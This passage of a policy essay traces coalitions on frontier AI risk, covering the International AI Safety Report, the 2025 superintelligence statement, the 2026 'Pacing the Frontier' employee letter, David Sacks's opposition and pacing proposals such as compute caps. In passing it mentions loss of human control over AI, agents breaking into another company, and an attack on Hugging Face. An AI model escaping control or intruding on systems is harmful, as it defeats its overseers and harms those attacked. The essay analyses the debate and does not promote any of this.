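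| Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. | Whether AI that improves itself would lead to superintelligence. |

Both teams want companies to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to test systems during training and at the end of it. They also favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which many people would not expect from anyone who fears extinction.

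Some of this agreement is temporary. Neither team expected strong AGI before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team agreed with this "only barely", while Narayanan and Kapoor thought strong AGI was far off. If AI research accelerates sharply in 2029, the two teams could read the same reports and want opposite policies. They have at least said in advance that the arrival of strong AGI within the decade would count against the normal-technology view.

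The joint essay does not discuss a halt to training, on which the two teams would probably have disagreed. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side rejects the claims that control without alignment is enough and that people should not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. No AI ethicist helped write the joint essay, so it does not show what that community would accept.

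### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report* instead publishes the disagreement along with the evidence. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. Hinton, Narayanan and Kapoor all contributed. The report summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations.

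Where the experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion instead of looking for a compromise. It records that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it not very likely but severe enough to deserve attention. A skeptic can therefore contribute without endorsing the fear of extinction, and a minister who reads the report can't honestly claim that scientists all agree.

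But the description does not include how many experts hold each view. If five of the 100 think loss of control is implausible, a government should probably treat the matter differently than if 50 do. An anonymous poll of the contributors would provide these numbers and help answer anyone who suspects that Bengio, who is deeply worried himself, has influenced the result.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

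On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement with a much stronger demand. Its signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000 signatories.

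*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. They all believe that people should stay in control of technology and have a say in its direction, but their other reasons vary widely. Russell mentions extinction, the former Irish president Mary Robinson writes about human rights and inequality, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to companies that use AI to hook children and sell advertising.

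The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. An accelerationist would refuse because people could die as a result of the delay, while someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse because enforcement would concentrate power.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text does not specify who would measure the scientific consensus or how large a majority would count. If 80% of researchers thought a system was safe, Russell and a company could both claim the wording supported them.

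The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who supported the current, unregulated development of AI. It would therefore cover people who want slightly stricter rules and people with no opinion, so 64% is the better figure to quote.

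AI companies kept building more capable systems. The Future of Life Institute presented Bannon's and Rice's signatures on the statement as a sign that both Republicans and Democrats want rules for AI. Two signatures are poor evidence of what either party wants, but the statement did connect people who would rarely work together. In March 2026, conservative, progressive and civil society groups published shared "pro-human" principles on AI.

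### Religious groups, unions and political parties

The religious leaders who signed the 2025 statement did not adopt the language of AI safety. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and said he wanted AI tools that cure diseases. Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, wrote about relieving suffering and helping people flourish. The Vatican's 2025 document on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, deals mainly with human dignity, work and relationships, and raises existential risk in a passage on weapons that kill without human control. A safety group that wants a church's help could therefore start with autonomous weapons or human dignity, but it should not assume that a leader's signature commits the congregation.

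Unions care about who controls AI at work. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks. The bill would have required safety plans and independent audits and made companies liable for harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*. The union's more urgent aim was to stop studios from using digital copies of performers without their consent. Newsom signed two bills on digital copies that September but vetoed SB 1047, so the union got what it most wanted and its safety allies got nothing. Allies with different priorities should discuss beforehand what each will do if the other wins first.

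A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. Its provisions are close to the policies that all three of the legislator's advisers would support.

Some groups on the left would prefer a fight with the companies to an alliance that includes them. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* recommends organising workers and treating AI as a struggle over power. Others want to stop data centre construction. Guggenheim (2026) writes in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that the idea of a moratorium was becoming mainstream among Democrats by July 2026. Someone who fears extinction might welcome one because training needs enormous computing power. But a moratorium would leave existing data centres running and could block computers that a hospital needs.

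Conservative allies may want no part in that campaign. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from AI companion apps. The project includes training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. It has little to do with superintelligence, and the institute will have to find out separately whether DeSantis would support limits on AI companies' most advanced research.

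### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

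Within a day 1,224 people had signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi quotes a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of its employees), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, so the low percentages do not show that most employees disagreed. Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

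The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how little the signatories had in common. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

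One signatory, Laura Weidinger of Google, even started from the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* quotes her as writing that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people had better be deliberate about how they introduce it.

The wording made this range possible. Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling", citing the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of agents breaking into another company, while some signatories mean machines that cover the continents with factories and crush humanity. Zvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but thinks the organisers were right, because a more explicit letter would have had fewer signatures. Both have a point, since Sawyer signed because the phrase was vague, but if the government ever asks whether it is time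 to slow down, he and Gao may give opposite answers and each could cite the letter.

Some critics suspected a more selfish purpose. The AI Daily Brief lists charges of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, which gave the critics some evidence. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Their involvement makes a purely corporate plot less likely, but doesn't answer the complaint that the companies were helping to write a request for their own regulation.

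AI ethicists had made this complaint long before. At Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute warned that if industry shaped the discussion, governments would pass rules that protected the largest companies, according to the institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, supported by a third party, rather than a pause itself. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want a neutral third party to check that other companies have slowed down too, because no company can safely slow down alone.

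### Opposition from the White House and accelerationists

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, rejected that explanation. When Amodei and Altman backed pacing in September 2026, he told them to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow it down themselves. He adds that they have selfish reasons to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and courts could make a company pay for a damaging cyberattack. He accuses them of wanting permission to form a cartel and government approval to replace their liability for harm.

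The dispute is over what a company loses by slowing down alone. Axios describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If Sacks is right about customers and lawsuits, caution is in each company's financial interest and there is no dilemma. That may be true of making a finished product more reliable, but it is less likely to be true of delaying the next model, since a rival can use the delay to overtake.

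In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also wrote, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October and claimed that the latest ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google's progress weakens Sacks's claim of a duopoly, but Anthropic's delay gives some support to his claim that a company can slow down without permission, at least for six weeks.

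Sacks also objects that METR, which might inspect the companies, is too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who want outside audits should take this seriously whatever they think of his motives, because AI ethicists have similar doubts about who would inspect the companies. A law could let a public agency assign the auditors and bar anyone with a financial stake in the company or its rivals.

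He expects China to refuse any global agreement. Many opponents of pacing add that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. The estimate is uncertain, and ChinaTalk accepts that limits on computing power would reduce the American lead, but an American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat too.

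Accelerationists worry most about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also repeats the accelerationist complaint that regulation favours large companies, although rules aimed only at the largest companies wouldn't apply to a start-up until it grew. Worry about the regulator is a good argument against a powerful licensing authority, but a much weaker one against protecting whistleblowers.

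The White House itself is divided on AI. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Sacks persuaded Trump in May to scrap an order that would have given the government longer to review AI models. Trump later signed a slimmer version at the urging of his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent feared that AI cyberattacks could wreck the banking system. That makes him a possible ally for a safety group on security rules, whatever he thinks about extinction.

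Both sides of this dispute have money at stake. Sacks's firm has holdings in SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before Amodei published his proposals for legislation, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Industry influence can also produce weak rules or none. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator after they spoke to Trump.

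Party politics makes cooperation harder. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" and that the call for pacing might be an "election-season psyop". A Republican who privately worries about AI may stay silent if colleagues treat the worry as a Democratic campaign tactic. Safety groups can make this less likely by asking Republicans to help write a proposal rather than to endorse a finished one.

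### From a shared phrase to a law

Supporters of pacing soon had to back particular rules. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, while Sacks would call such coordination a cartel.

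A week after the employees' letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed ways to control when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. They acknowledged that people might want this for many reasons, but chose proposals that would minimise existential risk. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) published a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to disclose how they use their computing power and auditors to check the figures. Companies would then have to move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. In their illustration, that research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

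The legislator's three advisers could probably all support the disclosures. The skeptic would learn whether AI research is speeding up, and the ethicist would have figures that companies now keep private. The skeptic would not support the limit on research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but the skeptic doesn't expect one and so would see no value in delaying it.

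Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the letter, but their leaders proposed different limits on 30 November. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company could comply with one rule and break the other, so Congress cannot simply enact what the industry agreed on in July.

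The November elections improved the chances of some legislation. In Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an advocate of AI regulation counts 56 Democrats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a presidential veto.

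Wiblin thinks large majorities may support whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, but he is more confident about support for measures against China. He expects both parties to back stricter export controls and rules requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft. A senator may want these measures so that the United States wins the race, while Wiblin wants them partly because they would strengthen the United States' position if it ever negotiated an AI treaty with China. They can support the same measures despite these different aims until someone proposes such a treaty.
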